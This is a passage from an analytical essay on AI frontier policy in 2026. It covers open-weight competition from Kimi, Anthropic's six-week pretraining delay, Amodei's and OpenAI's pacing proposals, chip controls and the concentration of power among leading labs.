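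A follower could also match the leader on a benchmark before matching it in practice. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* argues that open-weight models have kept up better on well-known tests than in varied work as agents. By October its writer, Nathan Lambert, was less sure that the alarm about open weights was misguided. One of the discussion questions in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026) was whether he and his co-host had been wrong about open weights and cybersecurity.

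### Less money for safety and more pressure to race

Commey's analysis assumes that the laboratory has already finished its model, so it leaves out how competition affects the next one. A leader that expects followers to catch up may decide that it does not have time to be careful.

In November 2026 Anthropic made several sacrifices for the sake of caution. It delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect their weights better and improve their alignment, meaning how reliably they act as intended. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Dozens of staff had already moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were moving. For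 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on improving future models.

Open-weight competition makes holding a model back more expensive. While Anthropic waits, customers can use Kimi, which also lowers the price Anthropic can charge and leaves it less money for work that brings in no immediate sales. There is little sign so far that this has reduced safety work. Anthropic's revenue has kept growing, and it moved people into safety after K3's release. But more revenue does not guarantee more caution, because a company can also spend it on training stronger models sooner.

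The pressure to race is easier to see. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead over China, and almost half of the three-month lag that Raschka measured in December.

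How much a leader's delay shortens its lead depends on how much the delay also slows followers. If a share *c* of the delay passes on to a follower, a delay of *d* weeks postpones the follower's next model by *c* × *d* weeks and shortens the lead by (1 − *c*) × *d* weeks. With a lead of 13 weeks and a delay of six, a follower that works independently (*c* = 0) cuts the lead to seven weeks. If the follower can only copy (*c* = 1), the lead stays at 13 weeks, and an open-weight version of the new capability arrives six weeks later.

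The main reply to the argument about racing is that leaders set much of the pace for followers, who copy them. Chinese developers are accused of distilling American models and have far fewer chips for their own research. The lag was about as short in 2024 as in late 2026, even though the frontier moved a long way in between, as one would expect if *c* were high. But the lag could also have stayed short because leaders and followers benefited from the same published research. And followers can copy whichever leader is ahead, so a delay at Anthropic would barely slow them if OpenAI and Google carried on.

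In *An open letter to Dario*, Gold (2026) takes this reply to its extreme. He proposes a law requiring open weights for any model a company offers to the public, and expects it to slow frontier progress because leaders would have little exclusive revenue to race for. However, he exempts internal models, so a company could keep its best model to itself and use it to speed up its own research, which is the kind of progress that worries Amodei most.

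### Agreements that followers have not joined

If one company's delay is too weak, several could slow down together. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes a plan that starts with outside evaluators inside each company, continues with coordination among companies in democracies, and ends with coordination between governments, including authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. He also thinks American companies lead by only 6 to 12 months, so they would lose that lead by taking the extra time unless Chinese developers slowed down too.

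Amodei's November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes legislation. A government agency, or testers it licensed, would examine frontier models for dangerous abilities, and the government could block a training run as well as a release, according to *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026). Companies would have to show that their safeguards matched a model's capabilities before going further.

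On the same day, 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Parekh adds that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September, but that its proposal has no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, considers the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

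| | Amodei's legislation | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who would enforce it | Governments | Nobody named |
| American open-weight developer at the frontier | Probably covered, since the thresholds depend on capability | Covered if it agrees |
| Chinese open-weight developer | Beyond the reach of an American law on training | Covered if it agrees |

According to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026), Amodei has said that open and closed models should both go through mandatory safety tests before release, and that Anthropic has never supported a ban on open weights. An American law could stop Amazon from hosting an untested Kimi model, but it could not stop Moonshot from training one or putting the files online.

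If the American leaders agreed to stop at some level of capability, followers could reach that level a few months later and publish models equal to the leaders' best. The leaders would lose most of the quality advantage they charge for, and each would be tempted to break the agreement. The limit might still hold for a while, because followers that rely on copying would have no better model to copy. An agreement among a few laboratories would therefore last longest if no follower had enough chips and ideas to take the lead.

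Amodei's answer is to keep China from getting those chips. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he supports three bills on chip controls and thinks America's advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Better protection of model weights would help too, since a stolen model wipes out the lead immediately. But chip controls may encourage companies to publish weights, as Moonshot's shortage of computing capacity suggests, and they cannot recall a model already trained.

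### Concentration of power

Restraint by a few companies also leaves them in charge of a very powerful technology. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself and points out that Anthropic was in the lead when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Rules that hold back all competitors equally tend to preserve the leader's position. Commey similarly argues that withholding protects a laboratory's subscription revenue and control over its users, whether or not it makes anyone safer.

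Followers have the opposite incentive. Commey argues that a company may publish too readily if the release commoditizes a competitor's product while other people bear the harm from misuse. Neither a leader's wish to withhold nor a follower's wish to publish is therefore good evidence of what would be best for everyone else.

Open weights limit the leaders' power in some ways. A customer with downloaded weights keeps its model even if Anthropic closes its account or the American government blocks foreigners, as it did in June. OpenAI's own proposal says competition "helps prevent a concentration of power", and dozens of companies, including OpenAI and Google, signed a July letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes Anthropic as the most prominent company not to sign.

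Publishing weights spreads the use of a finished model much more than the ability to make the next one. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run K3, so governments, cloud providers and large companies gain its capabilities first. Training a successor takes far more chips. The leaders may also have stronger models that they use only internally, which a follower's release doesn't make available to the public.

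Concentration also creates safety risks. If a few companies hold the only capable models, one stolen password or political order could affect everyone who depends on them. Commey counts such losses in the score for controlled access. As they rise from low to high, the share of cases in which controlled access is best falls from 25.8% to 12.7%. So someone who accepts the same evidence about hacking can reasonably prefer open release if they fear political capture more than cybercrime.

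### When the follower wants limits

An agreement that includes China is more plausible if the Chinese government has its own reasons to control dangerous models, as its draft export rules suggest. The American and Chinese governments have also agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. But these steps fall far short of a shared limit on training, and neither country would easily let the other inspect its laboratories.

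Moonshot has already set a rule that its weights should not extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability. That frontier presumably includes models that leaders have built but not released to the public. Under such a rule, a leader can hold followers back by delaying the training of a more dangerous model, but not by training it and then restricting access.
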